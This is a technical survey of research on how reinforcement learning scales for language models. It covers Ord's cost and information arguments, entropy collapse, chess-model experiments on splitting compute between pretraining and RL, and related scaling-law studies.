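A developer with a reliable scaling curve can predict how much reward more RL compute will bring, but the gain may still not be worth the money. Toby Ord argued in 2025 that developers would soon find further RL compute not worth its cost. He first compared how much information a model gets from RL and from pretraining. He then used OpenAI's published training curves to estimate how much RL compute each improvement takes.

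### How much a rollout can teach

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, Ord first considers how much information a model gets from each token in pretraining. GPT-4 uses about 100,000 distinct tokens, so a model that knows nothing about text needs about 16 bits to identify the next one. A model that knows how common each token is needs about 11 bits. Near the end of pretraining, a model can predict much of the text from context, and Ord estimates that each token then gives it about 3 bits of new information.

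In RL, a pass-or-fail reward provides its maximum of one bit per rollout only when the policy succeeds half the time, because a more predictable result is less informative. If the success rate is $p$, the average information in bits is

$$-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

which is 0.47 at a success rate of 10% and 0.08 at either 1% or 99%. The tokens in the rollout don't add to this, since the model wrote them itself.

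Ord assumes that a rollout from an early reasoning model is roughly 10,000 tokens long. Pretraining on that many tokens, at 3 bits each, provides about 30,000 bits, while the rollout provides at most one. RL also needs more compute per token, about $8N$ operations by the counting rule, compared with $6N$ for pretraining. Pretraining therefore provides at least 40,000 times as much information per operation. If the policy succeeds in only 10% of its attempts, the ratio is about 85,000.

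Ord's ratio ranges from 1,000 to 1,000,000 because it grows with the length of the rollout. The low end corresponds to an answer of a few hundred tokens. For the high end, he considers tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, which OpenAI's o3 completed half the time, and guesses that each attempt used about a million output tokens. As developers move to longer tasks, each operation used for RL will provide less information.

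These figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and Ord warns that they don't measure how much it actually learns. Like Millidge, he points out that a bit about success at a task can be far more valuable than a bit about incidental wording.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) divides the information in a dataset into structure that a learner with limited compute can pick up and noise that it can't predict. In samples of web text, chess games and small images, structure was only a tiny fraction of the total, though text had the most. If 1% of the information in text were useful structure, the ratio of 40,000 would fall to 400. But rewards contain noise too, because a model can reach the right answer by bad reasoning.

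Developers could also give partial credit, so that each reward carries more than one bit of information, but Ord doubts that a model could get more than a few useful bits from such a score.

Ord's best guess is that RL succeeds despite these limits by teaching narrow skills in great depth. DeepMind's early Atari agents became superhuman at many games, but training on one game usually made it harder to learn another. Pretraining, by contrast, covers thousands of subjects that no developer had in mind, and each new GPT model had abilities that surprised even the people releasing it. Ord expects fewer such surprises from RL.

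An experiment by Tan and colleagues partly supports him. After RL on maths problems alone, Qwen2.5 models improved on maths tests they had not trained on, but barely improved at coding or science questions. The larger models got worse at logic puzzles. Narrow gains are most likely when training covers a single subject, though, so the result is weak evidence about RL on thousands of varied tasks.

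### What OpenAI's curves imply about cost

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), Ord separates two effects of RL: better answers at a given length, and the ability to make good use of much longer outputs. He compares Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic's first reasoning model, with its predecessor, Sonnet 3.6, on competition maths. Sonnet 3.7 used about 30 times as many tokens. Its score rose steadily with the logarithm of the token count, and Sonnet 3.6 scored only slightly below that trend, so most of the gain came from the extra length.

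This moves the cost from training to deployment. Ord estimates that the first reasoning models cost only about 1% more to train than their base models, but using one at its full ability could cost the developer 30 times as much per answer. Leading developers already spend more on running models than on training them.

To estimate the returns to further RL, Ord uses two graphs of scores on the AIME maths competition that OpenAI published with o1. Increasing inference compute, the compute used to produce an answer, a hundredfold raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while increasing RL compute a hundredfold raised it from about 33% to 66%. Because the RL curve is about half as steep, Ord concludes that going from 20% to 80% would take a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute. A later OpenAI graph covering both o1 and o3 shows a rise from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

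Ord also compares RL with pretraining. Two earlier studies estimated that increasing inference compute 1,000-fold improves performance about as much as increasing training compute 100-fold, which is roughly the increase between successive GPT generations up to GPT-4. His rule of thumb implies that a similar improvement from RL would take a million times as much RL compute.

| Increase in inference compute | Increase in RL compute for the same gain | Ord's evidence |
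|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 10 times | o1 compared with o3 |
| 100 times | 10,000 times | Training curves for o1 and o3 |
| 1,000 times, or one GPT generation | 1,000,000 times | Extrapolation |

If the two RL curves are extended exactly, RL compute would have to grow about 4,300 or 7,400 times to go from 20% to 80%, and about 280,000 or 640,000 times to match the gain from a GPT generation. These increases are still far out of reach.

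The low information per rollout doesn't explain the shallow slope by itself. If every rollout had the same length, the model would get a low but constant amount of information per unit of compute, which would shift the curve sideways on a logarithmic scale without making it flatter. But rollouts often get longer during training. If their length grows in proportion to the number of rollouts so far, compute grows as the square of that number, and a hundredfold increase in compute provides only ten times as much information.

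Scaling RL has been good value so far because RL began as a tiny share of training compute. If o1's RL cost 1% as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase raised the total cost of training by only about 9%. Once RL costs as much as pretraining, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, and each one after that multiplies it by nearly ten. Ord estimates that by November 2025, RL compute had grown about a millionfold while at most doubling the cost of training. Another millionfold increase from the scale of Grok 4 would take a million data centres like the one that trained it, each with 200,000 chips. He expected perhaps one or two more tenfold increases before RL stopped being cheap to scale.

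Whether a tenfold increase in RL compute pays for itself depends on how much people use the model. According to Ord, o3 needed about a third as many tokens as o1 to reach the same score, after about ten times as much RL. Suppose the current RL run cost $R$. Ten times as much RL costs another $9R$ and, at that rate, saves two-thirds of the cost of running the model at its current performance. The increase pays off if running the model would otherwise cost more than $13.5R$ over its lifetime. When RL costs 1% as much as pretraining, that threshold is 13.5% of the pretraining cost. When RL costs as much as pretraining, the threshold is 13.5 times the pretraining cost, which only a very heavily used model would reach.

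### Replies to the cost argument

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) calls Ord's framing useful but objects that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls fast. If the price of running a model fell tenfold, an output 30 times as long would cost only three times as much as the original did. Developers would still need longer outputs or more training to reach the next level, so falling prices help users of existing capabilities more than they help developers at the frontier.

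Epoch AI also calls the RL scaling data thin. Ord's training curves come from two OpenAI models and one type of maths test, and he says he has found none for other benchmarks. He notes that GPT-5 needed about a third as many tokens as o3 on two further benchmarks, which would fit his rule if GPT-5 had ten times as much RL, but the tenfold figure is inferred from the rule itself. One of the two studies behind the conversion to pretraining, by Andy Jones in 2021, used programs that play board games. The slopes were also measured on particular training recipes, and ScaleRL showed how much a recipe can change a curve.

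Ord concluded that developers might be losing the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence, partly because he thought pretraining had stalled. OpenAI's perplexity figures suggest that its base models improved a lot in 2026. Those gains undermine his broader conclusion, though they don't contradict his estimate of the returns to RL.

Another reply is that developers need not keep paying for long outputs. They can run a model for a long time on hard problems once, keep the successful attempts, and train the model to produce those answers more directly. *CoScale-RL* (Chen, Gao and Wu, 2026) uses a version of this called re-distillation, which fine-tunes the initial model on the last 100 correct solutions to each problem from an RL run. This combines gains from several separate runs at a much lower cost. The model still wrote about 8,000 tokens per answer, so the experiment shows that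 developers can transfer gains from RL, but not that they can shorten the outputs. *PEAR* (2025) targets length directly with an entropy-based reward and reports shorter reasoning without a loss of accuracy.

New tasks can also make further RL worthwhile after returns on the old ones have flattened, but only if the model sometimes solves them. Suppose a policy solves a problem with probability $p$ and makes $N$ attempts. Chen and colleagues calculate that the average number of rollouts that provide a learning signal is

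$$\hat N = N\big[1-p^N-(1-p)^N\big].$$

If the policy solves a problem 0.1% of the time, $\hat N$ is 0.25 for 16 attempts, so almost all of the compute is wasted. If fine-tuning first raises the success rate to 5%, $\hat N$ rises to 9, and the same number of attempts gives about 35 times as much useful signal.

Chen and colleagues found that fine-tuning on several solutions to each problem was a good way to raise that success rate. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on about 30,000 solutions to 4,700 combinatorics and probability problems. They ran RL on a problem only once the model could solve it at least 5% of the time, and increased the number of rollouts when training failed. Accuracy on held-out problems from the same collection rose from 2.6% to 14.2%. The ScaleRL recipe reached 5.8% when it started from a model fine-tuned on a similar number of solutions but only one per problem.

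Better preparation therefore let the same small model achieve more with RL. But a much larger reasoning model wrote some of the solutions, so part of the improvement came from outside the small model's own experience. On a broader set of reasoning puzzles, accuracy rose only from 6.0% to 6.8%, which is within the margin of error.

A developer can instead make more attempts at each problem. For the problem that the policy solves 0.1% of the time, about 40% of groups of 512 attempts contain a success. This helps explain why Cheng and colleagues found in *IsoCompute Playbook* that larger groups helped at larger budgets.

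### Why reward flattens as entropy falls

Cui and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, offer another explanation for levelling off. They fitted the relation between reward $R$ and the policy's entropy $H$ with the formula

$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b,$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants estimated from the run. As entropy falls, reward rises. Entropy can't fall below zero, so reward can't exceed $b-a$.

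For example, let $a=0.2$ and $b=0.9$. The reward is 0.36 at an entropy of 1, 0.57 at 0.5, and 0.68 at 0.1, and its ceiling is 0.70. A run that has reached an entropy of 0.1 can therefore gain only about 0.02 more, however much compute the developer adds. Raising the reward has used up nearly all of the policy's variety, so it rarely produces anything new that RL could reinforce.

*Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains why entropy falls by default. It proves that reinforcing an output lowers entropy if the policy already gave that output a high enough probability, and that discouraging such an output raises entropy. For example, a policy that chooses one answer 70% of the time and three others 10% each has an entropy of 0.94. Raising the most likely answer to 80% lowers entropy to 0.72, while raising one of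 the others to 20% increases it to 1.05.

In experiments with Qwen3-4B-Base, successful rollouts consistently had higher probability than failed ones. Reinforcing the successes therefore lowered entropy more than discouraging the failures raised it, even though GRPO's advantages average zero within each group. The fall in entropy then speeds up because RL further reinforces rollouts that are already likely.

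Lower entropy can have other drawbacks. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that severe entropy collapse was associated with stronger miscalibration, meaning that the model's confidence was a poorer guide to whether it was right.

### Controlling the entropy curve

If reinforcing successes lowers entropy and discouraging failures raises it, a developer can control entropy by choosing which rollouts to learn from. Li and colleagues' method, Entrocraft, leaves successful rollouts out of the update when entropy falls below a target range and leaves out failures when entropy rises above it. Inside the range, it uses both.

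With a constant target, training became unstable after about 200,000 samples. As the policy improved, failures became so rare that the updates meant to raise entropy relied on very few examples. The best schedule lowered the target range linearly from 0.6–0.7 to 0.1–0.2.

In the longest comparison, Li and colleagues trained the same model on up to 400,000 samples. The table gives average accuracy over 32 attempts per problem. Clip-Higher, from *DAPO*, raises the upper clipping limit. Cui and colleagues introduced Clip-Cov.

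| Method | MATH-500 after 100,000 samples | MATH-500 after 400,000 | AIME 2025 after 100,000 | AIME 2025 after 400,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75.2% | 76.6% | 9.9% | 9.4% |
| GRPO with Clip-Higher | 76.0% | 78.8% | 9.6% | 13.6% |
| GRPO with Clip-Cov | 76.5% | 77.5% | 10.9% | 15.0% |
| GRPO with Entrocraft | 76.9% | 79.9% | 13.1% | 16.2% |

Plain GRPO had nearly stopped improving after 100,000 samples, while the same model kept improving with Entrocraft. The algorithm therefore caused the early plateau, and a developer who mistook it for the base model's limit would have stopped training too soon. All three methods of preserving entropy beat plain GRPO by the end, so the evidence that preserving entropy helps is stronger than the evidence that Entrocraft is the best of the three. Entrocraft beat Clip-Cov by 1.2 percentage points on AIME, which has only 30 problems.

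The paper's claim about varied outputs is harder to accept. Its abstract reports a 50% increase in pass@k, but in the main comparison of methods, adding Entrocraft to GRPO raised pass@32 on AIME from 40.0% to 46.7%, a relative increase of about 17%, or two more problems solved.

Li and colleagues conclude that a policy can gain reward without losing entropy, so Cui's formula describes what standard algorithms usually do rather than a limit on RL in general. ScaleRL's batch-size experiments are also evidence against a universal formula, because two runs with almost the same entropy performed differently on other benchmarks. The best Entrocraft schedule still let entropy fall most of the way, so its advantage may come from reducing entropy more slowly.

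### Model size and repeated data

The power law that Tan and colleagues fitted to Qwen2.5 models also shows how returns to RL depend on model size. They trained each model with GRPO on about 50,000 maths problems, ordered from easy to hard, and measured the share of 500 held-out problems that it got wrong. They call this share the test loss, $L$. For a model with $N$ parameters and $C$ operations of RL compute, they fit

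$$\log L=-k(N)\log C+E(N),\qquad k(N)=\frac{K_{\max}}{1+N_0/N}.$$

$E(N)$ sets the starting level of the curve, and $k(N)$ sets how quickly errors fall. $k$ increases with model size toward a maximum, $K_{\max}$, and reaches half that maximum when $N=N_0$. A fit to models of up to 32 billion parameters predicted the 72-billion-parameter model's rate of learning well.

If $k$ is 0.1, ten times as much RL compute reduces the number of errors by about 21%, and halving the errors takes about 1,000 times as much compute. Such returns would support Ord's view that improvement through RL alone soon becomes expensive. However, the experiments used at most about $10^{20}$ operations, a tiny fraction of a frontier pretraining run.

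Larger models generally did better for the same RL compute, but the advantage shrank above 32 billion parameters. At first, the 32-billion-parameter model outperformed the 72-billion-parameter one at equal compute, because each of its steps used less compute, so it could take more of them.

With the total number of training samples fixed, a model with 7 billion parameters did about as well when it saw each problem 25 times as when every problem was new. At 100 repetitions it clearly overfitted, getting better at the training problems but worse at new ones. If 25 repetitions were also harmless in a run large enough to match DeepSeek-V3's pretraining compute, that run would need fewer than 3 million questions instead of the 43 million calculated earlier. However, the experiments lasted only about 100 steps, so they are weak evidence about a run that large.

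### Scaling laws in Starpilot and Craftax

Language-model studies usually measure a pass rate on one set of problems, which makes it hard to tell whether RL has more general scaling laws. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) looked for such laws in two video games, Starpilot and Craftax. They trained small neural networks from scratch and used small runs to predict the best settings, model size and performance of much larger ones.

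Average game score was a poor measure for this purpose because game points don't track learning smoothly. The researchers instead used Elo, the rating system used in chess. They tested every agent on the same game levels and treated each level as a match, which the agent with the higher score won. Elo rose by about 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax for each tenfold increase in compute. A 241-point lead corresponds to winning about 80% of matches.

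Trends fitted to runs of up to $10^{17}$ operations predicted performance at $10^{18}$ fairly well, with errors of about 6 percentage points in the implied win rate. At $10^{19}$, both agents scored about 80 Elo points below the forecast. The Craftax agent gained only about 98 points from that last tenfold increase in compute, less than half the fitted rate, though the team tried only one model size at that scale. It still achieved 54.0% on the game's benchmark, where the previous published best was 20.6%, after training on 135 billion frames instead of 4 billion.

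The choice of measure also affects Ord's argument. He treats going from 20% to 80% on AIME as a fixed amount of improvement, but how quickly a percentage score rises depends on how many problems are near the limit of the model's ability. The same increase in RL compute could therefore look like a poor investment on one test and a good one on another.

Zheng and colleagues also found that a smooth overall trend can hide reversals. In Craftax, the larger of two models did better at $10^{14}$ operations, worse at $3\times10^{14}$, and better again at $10^{15}$. The researchers think the agent was replacing one skill with another. It first learned to fight enemies, which was easy and earned rewards. It then learned to find the entrance to a dungeon, which earned more, and stopped fighting because the first level didn't require it. Replacing a skill took no extra capacity, so the smaller model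 benefited from seeing more of the game for the same compute.

They link this to "Ray interference", in which learning from one source of reward suppresses learning from another, and argue that some RL environments may have no reliable scaling law. They used only one algorithm, and their agents were far simpler than language models. But RL on a language model also combines many tasks with separate rewards, so a scaling curve measured on maths may not reliably predict how the next tenfold increase in compute would affect the other tasks.

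## How to divide a fixed budget between pretraining and RL

A developer with a fixed amount of compute can spend more of it on pretraining or leave more for RL. The split is right when moving a little compute from one stage to the other would no longer improve the model. Suppose that near this point, doubling pretraining compute would add $a$ percentage points to the pass rate and doubling RL compute would add $b$. The next operation then adds an amount proportional to $a/C_{\text{pre}}$ in pretraining and $b/C_{\text{RL}}$ in RL. The two are equal when

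$$\frac{C_{\text{RL}}}{C_{\text{pre}}}=\frac{b}{a}.$$

If doubling compute improves the model equally in pretraining and RL, an even split of the budget is best. If doubling RL compute helps only a quarter as much as doubling pretraining compute, the best RL share is 20%. The best RL share rises with the budget only if returns to pretraining shrink faster than returns to RL.

### The chess experiments

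To measure these returns, researchers have to pretrain many models for different lengths of time and then run RL on each, which would cost too much with large language models. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Jingyan Shen and colleagues did this with small language models that play chess.

They pretrained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, to predict the next token in human chess games from Lichess. The vocabulary has 81 tokens, and each move takes four: the piece, the square it leaves, the square it reaches, and a marker for special cases such as checkmate. The longest runs used about 52 billion tokens. They removed every game that passed through a position used in the later puzzles.

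The models then went through supervised fine-tuning on 33,000 puzzles with reasoning traces. These traces contain chess moves and no English. For each puzzle, a pretrained model sampled several ways the game might continue, and a program wrote them out one after another. The models learned to write such a list and then choose the best continuation from it.

For RL, the team used GRPO on about 62,000 other puzzles. The reward was 1 if every move matched the solution and 0 otherwise. The team ran RL for 1,000 to 5,000 steps on 36 combinations of model size and pretraining length, which covered only four model sizes (20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters).

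For each total budget, Shen and colleagues compared models that stopped pretraining early and received a lot of RL with models that pretrained for longer and received less RL. At small budgets, long pretraining with a little RL worked best, because extra RL couldn't make up for too little pretraining. The best RL share rose with the budget. For the 20-million-parameter model, it rose from 5% to 32% of operations.

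### A joint law for both stages

The team also found a formula that predicts the pass rate after RL:

$$R=f(L)+g(N,T)\,\log_{10}\!\left(\frac{C_{\text{RL}}}{10^{20}}\right).$$

$L$ is the pretrained model's loss on human games it did not train on, $N$ is its number of parameters, and $T$ is its number of pretraining tokens. $f(L)$ is the predicted pass rate after $10^{20}$ operations of RL, and $g$ is the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute. The fit uses puzzles of intermediate difficulty because the stronger models were near their limit on the easy ones.

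The fitted curve for the first term is

$$f(L)=0.031+130\,e^{-12.85L}.$$

Lowering the loss from 0.50 to 0.45 therefore raises the predicted pass rate from 24% to 43%. Pretraining also makes RL more productive. Pretraining on ten times as many tokens adds about 1.7 percentage points to $g$, and making the model ten times as large adds roughly 0.4 to 1.4 points.

Pretraining loss predicted performance better after a lot of RL than after a little. The rank correlation between the two strengthened from 0.93 at $10^{16}$ operations of RL to 0.99 at $10^{20}$. Models with lower pretraining loss kept their advantage after longer RL, at least in how many puzzles they solved.

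The team also fitted ScaleRL's S-curve to the ten runs with 20-million-parameter models. The estimated ceilings ranged from 0.12 to 0.47 and were higher for models with lower pretraining loss. This supports the selection view's claim that a stronger base model raises the ceiling. It is better evidence than ScaleRL's comparison of two different models because all ten runs used the same model size and RL recipe.

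Shen and colleagues tested the joint law by leaving out one run at a time and predicting it from the rest. The typical error was 1.9 percentage points. When they left out every run of the largest model, the error for those runs rose to 4.8 points, so predictions for even larger models may also be less accurate.

They then used the law to score combinations that nobody had trained, with up to 2 billion parameters and $10^{21}$ operations. As the budget increased and the best model size grew from 50 million to 680 million parameters, the best RL share rose from about 20% to 28%. By the rule above, the value of doubling RL compute rose from 25% to 39% of the value of doubling pretraining compute. The RL share rises more gently than for the 20-million-parameter model alone because a developer who can choose the model size can put extra pretraining compute into a larger network instead of only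 showing the same small network more games.

The trend towards RL matters more than the exact percentages. Many splits gave predicted pass rates within half a percentage point of the best, but the whole range of good splits moved towards RL as the budget grew.

Part of the extrapolated rise in the best RL share comes from the formula, which assumes that each tenfold increase in RL compute adds the same amount, while $f(L)$ levels off at about 68% as the loss approaches its estimated minimum of 0.412. If RL returns also flattened, as ScaleRL's S-curve implies, the best RL share could stop rising. But the measured runs show the same upward trend, so the trend is not an artifact of the formula.

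The team checked the law outside chess with a 1-billion-parameter language model pretrained mostly on mathematical text. They saved 14 versions, trained on 10 billion to 200 billion tokens, and gave each the same fine-tuning and RL on maths problems. As in chess, versions with lower loss did better after RL. Those with more pretraining tokens improved faster. The results support both parts of the law, but the team tested only one model size and did not calculate the best RL share for maths.

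### What RL did to the chess moves

All of these shares are for pass@1. During RL, the 20-million-parameter model's pass@16 rose quickly at first and then slowly, but the larger models' pass@16 stayed nearly flat and sometimes fell slightly. Spending compute on more pretraining often raised pass@16 more than spending it on RL. A developer who wants a model to find the answer at least once in 16 attempts should therefore spend less on RL than one who wants it right the first time.

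To see why, Shen and colleagues compared the probability of each legal move before and after RL, averaging over 128 sampled reasoning traces per puzzle. They found three main kinds of change:

- RL strengthened a correct move that was already among the policy's top three. This dominated on easy puzzles.
- RL raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the top three. This became more common on harder puzzles.
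- RL strengthened the policy's favourite wrong move while the correct move stayed outside the top three. This also became more common on harder puzzles.

In one hard puzzle, the pretrained model gave about 95% of its probability to a wrong move and almost none to the correct one. Fine-tuning spread the probability over many moves. During 750 steps of RL, the correct move became the most likely, although a wrong move kept substantial probability.

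Pass@16 can stay flat overall even when RL greatly improves some puzzles, because losses on other puzzles can cancel out the gains. Suppose a puzzle needs one move, and the policy plays it 4% of the time. The policy then has a 48% chance of finding the move at least once in 16 attempts. If RL raises the move's probability to 50%, success in 16 attempts becomes almost certain. If RL instead strengthens a wrong move and the correct one drops to 0.5%, the chance of success falls to 8%.

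The results are evidence against the simplest version of the selection view, in which RL only sharpens existing preferences. The team tested this by raising every move's probability to the same power and rescaling. After 750 steps, the best-fitting power was 1.35, but it accounted for only 17% of the difference between the fine-tuned and RL policies. The results are still consistent with a more careful version of the view, because a model sometimes makes a move that has a 3% or 4% probability. The comparison also starts from the fine-tuned model, so it doesn't measure how far RL moved the policy from the base model.

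### A model in which the best RL share eventually falls

Nishil Patel, Confavreux and colleagues (2026) reach a different conclusion about large budgets in *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines*. In their mathematical model, the best RL share first rises and then falls as the total budget grows.

One simplified model treats each stage as a single-layer network. Pretraining uses unlabelled data to identify which features carry useful information, and more data makes this more accurate. A classifier then uses those features to make a sequence of $T$ yes-or-no decisions. In supervised fine-tuning, it receives a label for every decision, but some labels are wrong. In RL, it receives a reward only when all $T$ decisions are right.

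If the classifier makes each of $T$ decisions correctly with probability $P$, it earns a reward with probability $P^T$. With six decisions, that is 1.6% for random guessing and 53% at 90% accuracy. The classifier therefore barely improves at first under RL, then improves quickly. Fine-tuning it before RL shortens the slow phase. Patel and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained a 1-billion-parameter language model on primary-school maths. With RL alone, the model's reward stayed near zero at first, while versions fine-tuned first improved sooner.

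When the team optimised pretraining, fine-tuning and RL together, pretraining received the largest share of the budget. As the total budget increased, RL's share first grew and then shrank, probably because longer fine-tuning improves the accuracy RL eventually reaches as well as how quickly it improves at first. When the team held pretraining fixed and increased the budget for the other two stages, the best split moved towards fine-tuning. Noisier labels moved it back towards RL.

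The chess study and the mathematical model differ in several assumptions that affect the best share.

| Assumption | Chess study | Mathematical model |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Same recipe for every run | Competes with RL for compute |
| Pretrained features | RL can change them | Frozen after pretraining |
| Cost of RL | Higher per token than fine-tuning | Same per episode as fine-tuning |
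| Returns to RL compute | Same gain from each tenfold increase | Limited by the pretrained features and the fine-tuned starting point |

The mathematical model keeps the pretrained features frozen, which is a severe limit. No amount of RL can bring the error below a floor that falls with the square root of the amount of pretraining data, so halving the floor takes four times as much data. The model also leaves out the cost of obtaining labels, which could make RL the better choice even when fine-tuning uses less compute.

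The chess study, conversely, never varied the amount of fine-tuning, so it can't show whether more fine-tuning would have been a better use of the compute that went to RL. The two results may both be right, since they answer different questions. The best split could give RL more compute relative to pretraining and supervised training more relative to RL.

### Mid-training and RL on the same budget

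Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) tested that competition directly in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They pretrained a 100-million-parameter model on 10 billion tokens of artificial word problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations to solve. They then divided a fixed budget between mid-training and RL, both on problems that took 11 to 14 operations. They counted an answer as correct only if every reasoning step was also correct.

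The best split between mid-training and RL depended on how hard the test problems were. On new problems with 11 to 14 operations, spending 20% of the budget on RL gave the best pass@1. On problems with 15 to 20 operations, which neither stage had covered, spending 80% on RL did better on both pass@1 and pass@128. Mid-training followed by RL also beat RL alone by 10.8% on these harder problems. This suggests some mid-training is worthwhile even when most of the budget left after pretraining goes to RL. The experiment can't show how much to spend on pretraining, because every model received the same amount.

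In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues varied the difficulty of the RL problems. RL never improved pass@128 on problems within the pretraining range, which the base model could nearly always solve in 128 attempts. It did improve pass@128 on harder problems when the model trained on tasks it could solve only occasionally. This may help explain the flat pass@16 curves in chess, where 70% of the RL puzzles came from the two easiest of five difficulty levels.

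The content of the pretraining data also mattered. The researchers introduced a second type of story problem and included only its simplest examples, with two operations, in pretraining. When these made up 0.1% of the data or less, RL failed to teach the model to solve harder problems of that type. At 1%, RL succeeded even on problems with 20 operations. A small amount of well-chosen pretraining data can therefore achieve what much more RL compute cannot, and a budget measured only in compute does not account for this.

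### Why heavy RL could favour smaller models

Developers also have to decide how to divide pretraining compute between model size and data. The usual reference is the Chinchilla rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter, named after a 2022 DeepMind model. Training on more tokens per parameter than this is called "over-training". It takes more compute than reaching the same loss with a larger model, but the smaller model takes less compute to run.

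RL gives developers another reason to over-train, because generating rollouts means running the model many times. Reiner Pope, who heads the chip startup MatX, estimated in a lecture for the Dwarkesh Podcast that RL could push over-training to 100 times the Chinchilla amount.

The counting rule shows how balancing costs could lead to a figure that large. Suppose a model with $N$ active parameters pretrains on $D$ tokens, generates and learns from $R$ rollout tokens, and later produces $U$ tokens for users. Its lifetime compute is about

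$$C=N(6D+8R+2U).$$

A smaller $N$ reduces all three terms, but the model then needs a larger $D$ to reach the same loss. Hoffmann and colleagues, who derived the Chinchilla rule, estimated that the exponents relating loss to model size and data are about 0.34 and 0.28. With these exponents, the model size that minimizes lifetime compute for a given loss depends on the fraction of that compute used for pretraining.

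If pretraining, RL and serving users each take a third of lifetime compute, the most compute-efficient model is about a quarter of the Chinchilla size and trains on ten times as many tokens, or 38 times as many per parameter. If pretraining takes only a quarter, tokens per parameter rise to about 100 times the Chinchilla amount. Real models have moved in this direction. DeepSeek-V3 used 400 pretraining tokens per active parameter, 20 times the Chinchilla amount, and V4-Pro used about 670. The comparison is rough because the Chinchilla rule came from models that use all their parameters for every token.

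A larger RL budget can justify more pretraining. If a developer splits compute equally among pretraining, RL and deployment, the smaller model takes about 2.6 times as much compute to pretrain as the Chinchilla model with the same loss. The developer recovers the difference because the smaller model uses less compute during RL and deployment.

The calculation assumes that a small model and a large one with the same pretraining loss need the same number of rollout tokens. In the chess study's joint law, however, the gain from RL depends on the amount of compute used, not the number of tokens. A model half the size can generate more rollouts with the same compute, but it gets no benefit from the extra ones. The best number of pretraining tokens in that study stayed close to the Chinchilla amount. But the law leaves out the compute needed to serve users, which would favour smaller models even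 if RL did not.

### Training without separate stages

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* that developers don't need to choose a single point at which to stop pretraining and start RL, because one algorithm can learn from text and from rewarded rollouts at the same time.

Their method builds on MaxRL, a form of RL that learns only from successful rollouts. Each success gets a weight of one divided by the success rate on that problem, and each failure gets zero. If one attempt in four succeeds, the successful rollout has a weight of 4. The model then learns to predict the tokens of that rollout in the same way that it learns to predict a web page. With a changing mixture of data sources, the loss is

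$$L(\theta)=-\sum_s \lambda_s(t)\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim s}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

Here $s$ is a source, such as web text, mid-training data or successful rollouts, and $\lambda_s(t)$ is its share of the training examples at time $t$. In conventional training, one source has a share of 100% until the developer switches to the next, whereas unified training can use several sources at the same time.

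Song and colleagues compared unified and staged training on a 124-million-parameter model that learned to solve logic puzzles. In unified training, they mixed mid-training data into the last part of pretraining and again into RL. The best unified runs finished with higher accuracy than the best staged ones. At equal total compute, unified training had the highest accuracy at the smallest and largest budgets, and staged training had the highest accuracy at budgets in between. Staged training also did better on pass@16, except on puzzles larger than any in training, where unified training did better on both accuracy and pass@16 at almost every budget. The comparison is somewhat biased toward unified training because the researchers tried only six staged configurations but a wider range of mixtures.

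Once the stages overlap, the RL share becomes a schedule rather than a single number. It also depends on whether developers measure it in tokens or compute. Suppose half the tokens the model trains on come from rollouts. By the counting rule, each of those tokens requires $8N$ operations and each ordinary token $6N$, so RL uses 57% of the compute. If only one rollout in four succeeds and the developer discards the rest before training, each rollout token kept for training requires $14N$ operations, and the RL share of compute rises to 70%.

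The pretrained prior is also harder to identify in unified training. In staged training, it is the distribution of one saved model, and a KL penalty can measure the policy's distance from that model. In unified training, the model can keep training on the original text throughout RL, which pulls the policy towards the text distribution instead of a frozen model. Training on text lowers KL(text ‖ policy). This helps preserve the model's ability to predict the text, but only indirectly restricts what it writes during RL.

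In experiments with a 0.76-billion-parameter model, researchers included up to 5% mid-training data during RL on maths. The model became better at predicting text of that kind, while ordinary RL made it worse. Maths accuracy fell only slightly. A strong KL penalty also limited the loss of general ability, but it substantially reduced maths performance, and none of the penalties they tried matched the overall results of mixing. The mixed models were less accurate than the staged model on coding at first, but became more accurate after further RL on code.

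Pretraining and RL remained largely separate stages in these experiments, since most of the pretraining came before any RL and produced a recognisable base model. Song and colleagues say that their results do not amount to a predictive scaling law, so nobody yet has a formula for the best mixture of the two at a larger scale.

### How far small experiments reach

The chess law was fitted at budgets far below those of frontier models, and even its extrapolations stop at $10^{21}$ operations. DeepSeek-V3's pretraining used about 3,300 times as many, and a run of $10^{27}$ operations would use a million times as many.

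In the chess study, the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.63, so going from 50 million to 680 million parameters takes about 60 times as much compute. The best RL share rose by 8 percentage points over that range, or between 4 and 5 points for each tenfold increase in compute. If that rate continued up to DeepSeek-V3's scale, the best share would be about half. But this rough estimate extends the trend by four or five powers of ten when it was measured over less than two, and in Patel and colleagues' model such a trend can reverse.

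Shorter extrapolations can be inaccurate too. Zheng and colleagues used small runs to predict the best network size for a Starpilot agent trained with ten times as much compute, and their prediction was 31% too high. However, an agent of that size performed almost as well as one of the best size. The flat peak in the chess study suggests that a developer could likewise get the RL share somewhat wrong and lose little performance.

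Besides differing in scale, a general-purpose model needs broad knowledge that comes mostly from pretraining, while a chess model needs only the one skill that RL trains. A split chosen to maximise the pass rate on puzzles would therefore probably give a general-purpose model too little pretraining. Cheng and colleagues add that returns to RL depend on how the base model interacts with the set of problems, as well as on total compute. Two developers with the same budget could therefore have different best splits.

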